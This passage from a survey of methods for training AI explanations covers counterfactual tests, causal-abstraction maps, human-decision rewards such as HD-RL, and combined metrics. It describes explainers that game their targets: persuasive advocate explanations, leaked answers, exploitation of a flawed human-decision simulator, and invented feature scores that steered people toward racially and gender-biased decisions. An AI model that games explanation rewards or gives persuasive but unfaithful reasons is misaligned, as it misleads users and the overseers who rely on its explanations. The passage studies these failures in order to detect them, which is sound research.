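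But their results were disappointing on the most important question for explanations, whether a description reveals what caused the model's answer. They showed Qwen 30 questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. If Qwen answered wrongly, they removed the square to test whether it had caused the error. A judge then had to predict the result of this test from the description alone. The judge's success didn't improve after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the method clearly helped.

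In the running example, all 100 prompts contain a suggested answer, so the activations may well represent the suggestion every time. Even a perfectly accurate description could then mention the suggestion 100 times without revealing which 30 answers it decided. Finding those 30 requires changing something, such as the prompt, and checking whether the answer changes.

### Training models to predict interventions

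Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used the results of such experiments as training data. They froze the explained model and trained copies of it, or other models, to answer three kinds of question:

- **Features.** What kind of text activates a given component of the model's activations? (These components are also called features, but they are parts of an activation and not pieces of the input.)
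- **Activation patching.** If an activation from one prompt replaces the corresponding one in another, does the output change, and to what? For example, the researchers might copy an activation from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of".
- **Input ablation.** Does the answer to a multiple-choice question change when a hint disappears from the prompt, and to what?

The study tested whether a model can explain itself better than another model can, an advantage it calls privileged access. It scored each feature description by how well a simulator could use it to predict where the feature would be active. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual activity, multiplied by 100, with Llama-3.1-8B as the explained model. The explainers were trained only on single features, so the last two columns test them on unfamiliar material.

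| Explainer | New components | Whole activations | Differences between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with aligned activations | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Description of the most similar training component | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

The 8-billion-parameter model explained itself far better than a 70-billion-parameter model could. It also needed less training data than Qwen. With 0.8% of the training examples, it reached 71% of its final performance on new components, while Qwen reached 35% of its own lower final performance.

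However, the older Llama-3-8B did just as well, so the advantage doesn't depend on being the same model. It seems to come from having similar activations. Training a layer to convert the smaller model's activations into the larger Llama's format greatly improved the larger Llama's performance. This kind of privileged access is useful for choosing an explainer, but it is closer to having compatible activations than to introspection.

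Each model also predicted the results of activation patching better for itself than the other model did. Qwen3-8B predicted its own full result 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B predicting Qwen's. Llama predicted its own 48.6% of the time, compared with 41.7% for Qwen predicting Llama's. But when Li and colleagues withheld the activation, Qwen still scored 59.9% on itself and Llama 45.2%, each higher than the other model scored when given the activation. Most of their success must therefore have come from the prompt and from familiarity with their own likely answers. A developer who uses this target should run the same comparison, because a high score may show little about whether the explainer can read activations.

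The evidence for an advantage in self-prediction was weakest for input ablation. Qwen correctly predicted its own results 62.7% of the time and Llama's 33.1% of the time, while Llama predicted its own 18.2% of the time and Qwen's 14.6%. As Li and colleagues point out, each model predicted its own results better than the other model's, but Qwen would still be the better explainer for Llama. Karvonen and colleagues later found no advantage for self-prediction on questions about edited inputs.

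### Interchange intervention accuracy

To explain how a model works, rather than only predict the result of a single patch, researchers can propose a complete procedure and test whether the model follows it. Suppose someone claims that a model adds two-digit numbers by computing a "carry". For 27 + 64, the last digits add up to 11, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11, the carry is 0. If the second sum's carry replaced the first's, the procedure would give 81 for 27 + 64.

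To test the claim, researchers run the model on both sums, copy the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carry from the second run into the first, and see whether the model answers 81. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the model and the proposed procedure agree:

accuracy = E[ 1{ model's answer after the swap = procedure's answer after the swap } ]

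The carry may not correspond to any particular number in the activation. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the activation into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back. Training adjusts the map to raise the accuracy, so the map can be gamed in the same way an explainer can.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions a perfect map exists between any network that solves a task and any procedure for solving it. The main conditions are that each activation preserves enough information to identify the input and that some activation can produce each possible output. A sufficiently complicated map can then act as a lookup table that identifies the two inputs, finds the answer the procedure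 would give, and supplies an activation that makes the network give that answer. Because the map itself contains the procedure, it can fit perfectly regardless of how the network solves the task.

The researchers built such maps in practice, using sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". With flexible maps, language models with random weights appeared to follow the proposed procedure with 100% accuracy, although they had learned nothing. Small trained models that couldn't do the task also appeared to follow it, though less closely.

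### Replies and a further problem

One response is to allow only simple maps. Linear maps can't act as general lookup tables, and in the experiment with names their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's learning of the task. But a network may store some information in ways that a linear map can't reach, so a failed search would be little evidence that the information is absent. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be.

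Another reply is to test the map on unfamiliar inputs. The proof guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. An ordinary held-out test had missed this because it used names from the training set. So the test inputs should differ from the training inputs in ways that wouldn't matter to the proposed procedure.

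*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defends the general approach. It notes that philosophers met a similar problem decades ago, when a loose enough mapping seemed to let almost any physical system count as running almost any program. Many philosophers responded by demanding stricter mappings. Geiger and colleagues also focus on which mappings to admit, and think the best test is whether the resulting explanation generalizes and predicts. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself establish where in the network each variable is, which also requires assigning each variable its own separate part.

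Even simple maps can make a model appear to use information that it doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female. Its output connects to nothing, so the model behaves exactly as before. A linear map can combine this neuron with a direction in the activation that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the combined coordinate between sentences then changes "is" to "are" according to the subject's gender, as if the model used gender to choose the verb.

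They found the same thing in real models, including in the addition task. Llama-3.1-8B solves these sums almost perfectly, but the simplest maps, which only rotate the activation, can't locate a carry in it. A slightly more flexible linear map appeared to find one, but deleting the two dimensions it used only lowered accuracy on the sums from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model didn't need this "carry" to add, though it isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a deleted component.

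Researchers disagree about how much such cases matter. As Sutter, Yao and colleagues recount, Makelov and others had described misleading interventions that exploit parts of an activation that have no effect on the output. Wu and others replied that a genuine representation may overlap with those parts, so using them doesn't make an intervention unfaithful. Sutter, Yao and colleagues object instead that the map joins two directions that are unrelated in the model. This objection is harder to dismiss when the deletion test supports it, but they admit that "unrelated" is difficult to define inside a neural network.

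The simplest precaution is to repeat the search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the map scores as well there, the map itself has learned the procedure. Li and colleagues avoid this problem in their patching experiments by copying activations directly, without a learned map. Their explainers can only predict the effect of a fairly crude swap, but that effect comes entirely from the model being explained.

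## Training explanations to improve people's decisions

A doctor deciding whether to accept a model's diagnosis needs to know whether it is right for this patient, not what swapping two activations would do. The decision target scores an explanation by how well people choose after reading it. Training on this target therefore requires a correct answer for every case, and either real people or simulated ones to make the choices.

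The score means little without comparisons. The explanation's own contribution is what it adds to the model's bare answer:

gain = accuracy with answer and explanation − accuracy with answer alone

Judging whether pairing a person with a model is worthwhile also requires measuring the accuracy of each working alone. If the model alone is more accurate than the pair, removing the person would improve accuracy more than the explanation does. Researchers call it complementary performance when the pair is more accurate than either alone.

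Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, define overreliance as the share of the model's wrong answers that people accept, and underreliance as the share of its right answers that they reject. Appropriate reliance means keeping both low. Suppose a model answers 100 two-choice questions and gets 70 right, and people working alone get 65 right:

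| What people see | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Underreliance | Overreliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 56 | 18 | 20% | 60% | 68 |
| A persuasive explanation | 66 | 27 | 6% | 90% | 69 |
| An explanation that exposes weak answers | 63 | 12 | 10% | 40% | 81 |

With the persuasive explanation, people make one more correct decision than with the bare answer, although they now miss nine errors in ten. In general, if an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same amount d, and the model is right a share A of the time, accuracy on two-choice questions changes by d × (2A − 1). Persuasion therefore raises accuracy whenever the model is right more than half the time. It can't raise people's accuracy above the model's own, which they reach by accepting every answer.

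The benefit of any explanation is also limited. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, recommend first calculating how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from the details of each case. In their example of a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy, those details raised the best achievable score by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter, compared with treating every patient the same. Guo, Ustun and Hullman also prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has the case and the model's answer gains nothing from an explanation computed from the two. An explanation therefore helps only by making it easier for people to use information they already have.

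### Explanations that nobody trained for decisions

Explanations improve people's decisions less often than one might expect. Guo, Ustun and Hullman cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions. About half of the studies included explanations, which did not significantly improve the decisions.

Many studies had reported improvements from explanations, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) observed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the model alone did better in these studies than people did, with or without its help. In one study, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time and people with a model's help 74.6%, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the model is so much better than the person, anything that makes people agree with it more often will look like a benefit.

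Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and models were about equally accurate. Around 100 crowd workers in each condition judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The comparison group saw the model's answer and its confidence. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted were right 88% of the time. On all three tasks, no type of explanation made people significantly more accurate than showing them only the answer and confidence.

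On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the model's answer helped people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. On book reviews, people scored about 5 points higher with explanations when the model was wrong, possibly because most of its errors were easy to spot. Explanations written by a person did no better. For the logic questions, one of the researchers had written supporting arguments for the right and wrong options in the same style, and readers can't use the quality of an argument to tell right options from wrong ones if every argument is good.

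Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, found a benefit from explanations. People judged whether a plate of food exceeded a certain fat content, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. They were right 46% of the time with no help, 68% when they saw the AI's answer and 74% when they also saw an explanation. They would still have done slightly better, at 75%, by accepting every answer from the AI.

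The same experiments test whether a developer could use a target that is easier to measure. One type of explanation showed four similar plates, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognized. When people had to predict the AI's answer, as in forward simulation, they were 64% accurate with both types, and they preferred and trusted the similar plates. When people had to make the decision themselves, they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists. But when the AI was wrong, they decided correctly 63% of the time with the similar plates and only 48% with the lists. A developer could not have identified the better explanation from the forward-simulation scores or from the decision-makers' preferences. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, while people making a decision can skip it.

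Newer studies with language models suggest that whether explanations improve decisions depends largely on whether readers can check the argument. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave groups of 20 students ten LSAT questions, of which the model got six right. Students who saw only the model's answers scored 48.5%. Those who also saw explanations from ChatGPT-5 scored 72.5%, above the model's own 60%. They accepted more of its right answers (89.2% versus 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% versus 27.5%).

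On visual puzzles, the same researchers found no significant benefit from any explanation. In a separate experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the model's answer, then fell to 48.8% when they saw the explanation, while their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. The results may differ from those on the LSAT because readers can check a verbal argument about a verbal question step by step, but have to translate a verbal argument about shapes into visual terms. The two tasks also used different models, and the groups were small, so the LSAT experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on the size of its result.

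People sometimes judge an AI's answers better when they see the evidence than when they read an explanation. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the extracted facts were wrong. Written explanations and retrieved passages both made checking faster than searching the full article. But people with explanations accepted more of the errors, while those with passages judged about as well as those with the full article. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* similarly divides remedies for overreliance into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is.

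### Making the explanations more persuasive

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) directly varied how persuasive the explanations were. The 320 participants judged either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction. Three of the four groups for each task also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had been prompted to make neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The predictions were right roughly 67–76% of the time, depending on the task and prompt. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

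None of the explanations raised people's accuracy, and the more persuasive ones didn't lower it, although the researchers had expected them to. People followed the prediction significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, and there was weaker evidence of the same effect for somewhat persuasive explanations. Extremely persuasive explanations had less effect on reliance, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. People also took much longer to respond to them.

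A further, unplanned analysis showed that when people saw only the prediction, they followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. Adding explanations raised their acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as their acceptance of right ones. The formula above shows why accuracy hardly changed. If a model is right 70% of the time, a 5-point rise in acceptance of both right and wrong predictions adds only 2 points to accuracy, and a larger rise for wrong predictions can cancel that gain.

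This experiment had no group of people working without the model, so it can't show how much the predictions themselves helped. Its result is evidence against asking a model to be convincing, but because the explanations weren't trained on people's decisions, it doesn't show whether rewarding correct decisions would work better.

### Training on a simulator of human decisions

Shu and colleagues tried this with a method called HD-RL. In their main task, readers judged whether a person or an AI had written a short online post. The researchers took 2,260 Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release and had GPT-5.4 summarize each one and write a new post from the summary. The explanations were lists of two to six hints beginning "Look for". They never included a verdict, because the researchers wanted readers to make up their own minds.

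Training had three stages:

1. **Collect decisions.** Three leading language models wrote hints for 2,712 of the posts. On a public website, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions with these hints. They were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.
2. **Train the simulator.** An unmodified copy of the language model Qwen 3.6 reads a post and its hints, and five small neural networks use its internal activations to predict what share of people would answer "AI".
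3. **Train the explainer.** Another copy of Qwen writes eight sets of hints for each new post, and reinforcement learning favours those with the highest rewards.

With q for the simulator's probability that a reader will choose correctly, the reward is:

reward = log q − 0.04 · (drift from the original Qwen) − 0.001 · (length in tokens)

The explainer never sees the correct answer while writing. Only the reward depends on it.

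The logarithm penalizes explanations that leave most readers wrong. A fall in q from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers the reward by 0.18, while a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers it by 0.69. For a post whose author is known, taking the logarithm doesn't change which hints score highest. But the explainer often can't be sure who wrote a post. If 70% of posts that look a certain way are AI-written, an explainer rewarded with q would do best by convincing every reader that such posts are AI-written. With log q, it does best when 70% of readers say "AI". The logarithm therefore discourages the explainer from being more persuasive than its knowledge justifies, but it also lowers average accuracy somewhat. Shu and colleagues leave a comparison of the two rewards to later work.

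They tested the result on 678 new posts with 1,277 volunteers, who made 14,789 decisions. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions, adjusted for differences between volunteers and between posts.

| Source of the hints | All posts | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 50.2 | 55.0 | 45.4 |
| Untrained Qwen | 51.2 | 59.9 | 42.4 |
| Untrained Qwen, shown helpful and misleading examples | 53.1 | 63.3 | 42.6 |
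| Qwen trained on people's preferences | 54.0 | 62.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen trained to classify posts correctly itself | 54.7 | 61.1 | 48.2 |
| Qwen trained on decisions by a language model | 55.2 | 61.9 | 48.3 |
| Qwen trained on the simulator of human decisions (HD-RL) | 63.8 | 66.7 | 60.8 |

HD-RL beat every alternative by more than 8 points. The next-best method was identical except that Qwen replaced the human volunteers, so the human data mattered. Qwen was a poor substitute because it was right 76.4% of the time with the original hints, while people were almost guessing. Preference training met its target, with people preferring its hints to the original ones 62.2% of the time, but it hardly improved their decisions.

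A second task gave a similar result. With HD-RL hints, volunteers correctly identified the party of a member of the US Congress from a short speech 61.7% of the time. They were right 50.7% of the time with the speech alone and 51.2% with hints from untrained Qwen given examples. The test included 480 people and 4,787 decisions.

The conditions of the main experiment did not all run at the same time, so some of the differences between them could come from who was visiting the website when each one ran. That is unlikely to explain a gap of 8 points or more, but it is a weakness in a study that otherwise assigned people at random.

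### What the hints taught people

Most of the improvement was on AI-written posts. One began with the writer feeling "pumped but pretty nervous too" about a new job. A hint can present this phrase as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests an AI, or as informal, emotional language, which suggests a person. GPT-5.4 judged that 81.4% of HD-RL's explanations of AI-written posts pointed towards an AI author, compared with under 40% for every other method.

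The direction of the hints may account for nearly all of the gain on these posts. In the first round of data collection, people correctly identified AI-written posts 65.3% of the time when the hints pointed to an AI and 37.3% when they pointed to a person. If readers responded to HD-RL's hints in the same way, they would be right 0.814 × 65.3 + 0.186 × 37.3 ≈ 60% of the time, close to the 60.8% observed. HD-RL seems mainly to have learned to point its hints toward the correct answer, so the hints in effect tell readers what to conclude. This would count as label leakage under forward simulation, but the decision target rewards it.

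No reader saw a model's answer alone, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the hints help more than a one-word verdict would. They may well not, because the version of Qwen trained to classify posts was right 85.6% of the time by itself, and a reader who followed it would have done far better than 63.8%.

### Exploiting errors in the simulator

Like the small reward models that Gao and colleagues tested, the simulator can be over-optimized if the explainer learns wording that affects it but not people. Its accuracy left room for this. When comparing two explanations of the same unseen post, it correctly picked the one that led to better decisions in 64.1% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

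After the final experiment, Shu and colleagues compared the simulator's predictions with what people did:

| What the explainer was trained on | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator of human decisions | 71.2% | 63.7% |
| Decisions by a language model | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| Its own classification accuracy | 48.4% | 54.7% |
| People's preferences | 51.4% | 54.3% |

The paper describes the simulator's fit as close, with an average error of 4.5 points when each condition is split by who wrote the post. But the only explainer the simulator overestimated was the one trained against it, by 7.5 points. Optimizing against a flawed proxy tends to produce this pattern, because the explanations with the highest predicted scores include many that the proxy overrates. People's decisions still improved a great deal, so exploiting the simulator's errors can't explain the whole result.

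Shu and colleagues did not directly test whether the explainer exploited the simulator. They could have saved copies of the explainer throughout training and shown people explanations from each one, to see whether human accuracy was still rising at the end. A second simulator, trained on other people's decisions and never used for rewards, would be a cheaper check, though it might share the first one's errors if it also relied on Qwen's activations. Updating the simulator with new decisions that people make using the trained explainer's hints would also help. Until someone runs such tests, a developer who adopts this method should trust only accuracy measured with people.

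### Better decisions without the model's reasons

Li and Yin provide the clearest evidence that an explanation can improve decisions without describing the model. They used the decisions of 272 people on four tasks to train a small network to predict how a person would respond to a case, the model's answer and LIME-style scores for each feature of the case. They then replaced the real scores with random numbers and adjusted these until the network predicted the decision they wanted. The procedure had no access to the explained model, and its only constraint was that the scores had to favour the model's answer overall.

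For the helpful version, a formula combined people's independent judgments with the model's answers to determine the desired decision. The invented scores led to significantly more accurate decisions than genuine explanations from LIME and SHAP (another method of scoring features) when people predicted incomes, predicted reoffending or detected biased text. They made no clear difference when people detected toxic text, a task people already got right more than 80% of the time.

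Li and Yin also used the method to bias people's decisions. In one task, they tried to get people to judge that men had high incomes and women had low ones, and in another, that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Decisions became significantly less fair on at least one measure in three of the four tasks. In both the helpful and harmful versions, people rated the invented explanations as transparent and useful as the genuine ones.

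We therefore can't tell from the quality of people's decisions whether an explanation is faithful. Correct advice, like the advocate's in the running example, improves decisions whatever the explained model's reasons were. A persuasive case for the model's answer also improves them, as long as the model is usually right.

### When better decisions are enough

Many users, such as someone who wants to know whether a post is AI-written or a plate of food is too fatty, have no interest in how a model produced its answer. Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue that explanations are valuable only insofar as they improve decisions, and that researchers too often pursue properties such as faithfulness without asking what those properties are for. This is a good argument when the correct answer eventually becomes known, errors are common enough to measure, and the user bears the consequences. The developer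 can then honestly describe the output as advice, though calling it the model's reasoning would still be false.

The argument is weaker when errors are rare. If a model is right 99 times in 100, an explainer that persuades people to accept every answer scores 99%. An explainer that helps them catch the one error, but also leads them to reject two right answers, scores 98%. The developer can correct for this by penalizing missed errors more heavily in the utility function, but the training data must also contain enough errors to learn from. If an error occurs once in 1,000 cases, a dataset the size of Shu and colleagues' would include about 21 decisions on it.

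Some explanations are also valuable because they reveal a fault in the model, even if they change few individual decisions. Bansal and colleagues mention doctors who noticed that a model treated a history of asthma as lowering a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Bansal and colleagues also worry about fields such as medicine, where the law or morality requires a person to make the final decision. If an explanation merely reassures the doctor, the doctor is still nominally in charge but no longer provides the check they were supposed to.

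People who contest a decision need to know the actual reason for it. Explanations that cite income may help loan officers make good decisions on average, because income predicts repayment. But if the lending model rejected an applicant because of their postcode, an explanation that cites income will lead them to appeal with payslips, without learning that their postcode was the reason.

An audit raises the same problem, but Guo, Ustun and Hullman's framework offers a possible response. In their framework, any use of an explanation can count as a decision, provided the person is uncertain about some true state of affairs. For example, a regulator deciding whether to approve a model might be uncertain whether it relies on postcodes. An explainer trained to improve this decision would have to convey something true about the model. But to train it, developers would need many models whose reliance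 on postcodes they had already established with counterfactual edits.

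## Combining targets and testing the result

An explainer that games one target often does badly on another. The advocate, for example, helps people choose well, but people can't tell from its arguments which answer the model gave. Developers can train on several targets at once, hoping that only an honest explainer will do well on all of them. Whether this works depends on which targets they combine.

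The running case makes the point with four assumptions:

- Raters approve of any good argument from the question's content, whichever answer it supports.
- Every explanation except the advocate's names the model's answer.
- Users accept that answer unless they read that the suggestion decided it, in which case they switch to the other option.
- Users always follow the advocate.

The table counts approved explanations, correct predictions of the model's answers and correct decisions, each out of 100. The column for counterfactual edits shows the G-mean times 100, where an answer counts as flagged only if the explanation attributes it to the suggestion.

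| Explainer | Ratings | Forward simulation | Counterfactual edits | Decisions | Total without edits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 250 | 350 |
| Silent | 100 | 100 | 0 | 70 | 270 | 270 |
| Always-blaming | 0 | 100 | 0 | 30 | 130 | 130 |
| Advocate | 100 | 70 | 0 | 100 | 270 | 270 |

With ratings, forward simulation and decisions combined, the honest explainer loses to both the silent one and the advocate. Adding counterfactual edits puts it 80 points ahead. It leads as long as the edits have more than a fifth of the weight of each other target, and at exactly a fifth it ties (250 + 100 × 0.2 = 270). Dropping the ratings instead of adding edits would also put it ahead, but only by 180 to 170.

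The honest explainer's lead depends on how the developer computes the G-mean. If the simulator adopts whatever answer the explanation supports, the advocate gets a G-mean of 76% even though it never mentions the suggestion. That would raise the advocate's total to 346, close to the honest explainer's 350. Requiring the explanation to name the cause widens the gap, but subtracting the no-explanation baseline wouldn't.

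Adding scores also lets an explainer offset a zero on one target with high scores on others. A developer can instead set a minimum for each target. If the minimum is 60, only the honest explainer passes.

Some failures don't appear in the table. An explainer that has learned only to recognize suggested answers would match the honest explainer's 350. But when the order of the options influenced an answer, it would confidently justify that answer by the content of the question. The table also can't be used to distinguish true reasons from invented ones on the 70 questions where the suggestion made no difference.

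### Training on mentions of a cue

The G-mean describes a whole set of explanations, but reinforcement learning requires a score for each one. Cheah and colleagues, for example, reward an explanation if it mentions an inserted phrase that changed the answer or omits one that didn't. In the running case, this reward alone would give the silent explainer 70 out of 100. Cheah and colleagues avoid this by balancing the data so that half the insertions change the answer, so an explainer that always or never mentions the phrase earns an average reward of 0.5.

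The measure of success is the correlation between influence and mention, which is 1 when explanations mention exactly the insertions that mattered and 0 when mentions are unrelated to influence. With insertions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", training raised the correlation from near zero to 0.66 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.61 for Qwen3-8B. The skill carried over to new sets of questions but hardly to new kinds of insertion. Llama trained on random adverbs reached a correlation of 0.18 when the insertions were users' opinions. This transfer did not appear in the reverse experiment or with Qwen.

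Cheah and colleagues also checked for two ways a model could game the reward. It could copy long stretches of the prompt to make sure it included the insertion, but they found no increase in copying. It could also write less to avoid mentioning anything irrelevant, and the explanations did become shorter, especially when they left out the insertion. An explanation can therefore become more accurate about one phrase while containing less information about everything else.

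Another weakness is that they computed the influence of each insertion only once, on the untrained model. If training changed the model's behaviour, some of the resulting labels were out of date, and part of the measured gain may come from the behaviour drifting towards the labels. They did not measure the drift.

### Predicting old and new cases together

*Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness* (Malladi and Srivastava, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train OPeX, an explainer with 8 billion parameters, on two scores. Recoverability measures whether a reader can use the explanation to recover the explained model's predictions on examples the explainer has seen. Simulatability measures whether a reader can predict the model's output on new inputs. OPeX reached about 0.99 on recoverability and 0.85 on simulatability, higher than GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B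 and human-written explanations. In user studies, its explanations improved people's classification accuracy by 15% over competent alternatives.

The two scores guard against different faults. A list of the model's answers to the seen examples would have perfect recoverability but be useless on new inputs. A broad description that ignored examples that didn't fit might do acceptably on new inputs but would score lower on the seen examples.

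The value of a simulatability score of 0.85 depends on how well the reader would have done without the explanation. On the scale that Mayne and colleagues use, that score represents half of the possible improvement over a baseline of 0.70, and a quarter of the possible improvement over a baseline of 0.80.

Neither score distinguishes the model's real reason from a factor that usually accompanies it. Suppose a lending model rejects everyone from one district and accepts everyone from another of equal size. In the rejected district 90% of applicants have low incomes, compared with 10% in the accepted one. The explanation "it rejects people with low incomes" then correctly predicts 90% of decisions on both seen and new cases, so combining the scores adds no protection against this error. The explanation is wrong for all of the 10% of applicants whose income is unusual for their district.

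Malladi and Srivastava define their goal as "behavioral faithfulness", meaning that an explanation reflects and predicts observable behaviour. The income explanation is fairly good by that definition, although it is false.

### Ten metrics with the same best answer

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses ten metrics instead of two. Its explainer scores the importance of each part of an input, such as an image patch, a word or a table column, from 0 to 1. All ten metrics measure how the model's output changes when parts are removed from the input or added to a blank one. Four check whether the importance scores match the size of the changes. The other six use only the order of importance, for example by deleting parts from most to least important and measuring how quickly the model's confidence falls.

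They replace the ten with one quantity to maximize:

removal score = correlation( total importance of the removed parts, change in the output )

The correlation is computed over many groups of removed parts. The paper proves that any set of importance scores that is optimal for every collection of groups is also optimal on all ten metrics. The conference version, *Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability* (2026), bases its training objective on this proof.

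The "if" matters, because such scores don't always exist. Consider again a prompt in which either a professor's opinion or an answer key is enough to sway the model, and suppose that a phrase in the question also has a small effect:

| What someone removes | Fall in the model's confidence |
|---|---|
| Answer key | 0 |
| Phrase | 0.2 |
| Opinion and phrase | 0.2 |
| Opinion and answer key | 0.6 |

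Comparing the first two rows shows that the phrase needs a higher importance score than the key, but comparing the last two shows the opposite. No list of scores can satisfy both requirements, so there is no guarantee that one list will be best on all ten metrics for this model.

To train DeepFaith, Guo, Ding and colleagues generate explanations with existing methods, discard near-duplicates, and discard any explanation that falls below a threshold on any of the ten metrics. The explainer first imitates the remaining explanations and then gradually switches to the removal score:

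loss = α · imitation error − (1 − α) · removal score

The weight α starts near 1 and declines towards 0. In four representative tasks, this combination did better on every metric than either part alone. When the explained model predicted people's age group from health data, one correlation metric was 0.95 with both parts, 0.56 with imitation only and 0.54 with the removal score only. Training on the removal score from the start tended not to converge, and an explainer trained only by imitation could not do much better than the methods it copied. So combining targets can help in a way unrelated to gaming, by using one target to give the explainer a good starting point for the other.

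On each of 12 tasks with images, text or tables, DeepFaith had or tied for the best average rank across the ten metrics. Its average ranks ran from 1.8 to 4.4, against 8 to 14 other methods, so other methods still beat it on some metrics. A larger problem is that the same ten metrics were used to select the training examples and to grade the result. High ranks therefore show that the training succeeded in optimizing those metrics, but showing that the importance scores are faithful would take a test outside the ten.

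### Whether the parts fail independently

Adding a second check helps only if it is likely to catch unfaithful explanations that the first one misses. Suppose each check misses 20 of 100 unfaithful explanations. If their misses are independent, the second check catches about 16 of the 20 that the first one missed. If both checks tend to miss the same explanations, the second might catch only 5 of those 20.

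Training makes the overlap matter more, because an explainer can learn to produce more often the kind of explanation that made up 4 in 100 before training. A developer should measure the overlap on the trained explainer's output as well as on a sample collected before training.

Disagreement between metrics is poor evidence that they are independent. Guo, Ding and colleagues show that faithfulness metrics can rank the same image explanations differently, although their theorem implies that one explanation could rank first on all ten metrics. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) offers a better guide. It breaks a broad class of these metrics into three components: which altered inputs they compare with the original, how they assess each comparison, and how they combine the assessments. Two metrics that use the same altered inputs will share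 any fault in those inputs, even if they differ in the other two components.

Hsia and colleagues used a fragment detector to inflate both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which test a model on incomplete inputs. DeepFaith's ten metrics also rely on incomplete inputs. DeepFaith keeps the models it explains frozen, so training the explainer can't make them detect fragments, but a model's response to a half-blank image still may not reflect how it treats a whole one.

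A developer gets more protection by leaving at least one different kind of check out of training altogether. *LIFT* (2025), a method that trains a model's reasoning by intervening on its steps, includes a test that doesn't use the altered steps. It cuts off the reasoning before a given step and measures how far the probability of the answer falls:

truncation score = log P(answer | question, all steps) − log P(answer | question, earlier steps only)

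This avoids errors caused by altered steps that are unnatural or inconsistent. But it is only partly independent, because both procedures examine how the answer depends on the written reasoning. Neither would reveal the influence of a professor's opinion in the prompt if the reasoning never mentions it.

### Matching checks to forms of gaming

Since no single check covers every form of gaming, it helps to choose checks by the failure each one can catch.

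| Form of gaming | Check that catches it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A pleasing story | Remove the suspected influence, see whether the answer changes, and tell the reward model the result | Influences nobody thought to remove |
| A leaked answer | Compare with no explanation and with a text that only states the answer; predict other questions | Reasons that usually accompany the real one |
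| A private code | Use a reader that never trained with the explainer; make one claim false at a time | False details on which the score doesn't depend |
| A claim too vague to fail | Predict cases with both outcomes, and count how many the explanation settles | Precise claims about things that hardly matter |
| Behaviour altered to fit the account | Score the explanations against a saved copy of the original model | Changes from before the copy |
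| Good advice unrelated to the reasons | Require the explanation to name what an edit shows to be the cause | Invented reasons for answers that no edit tests |
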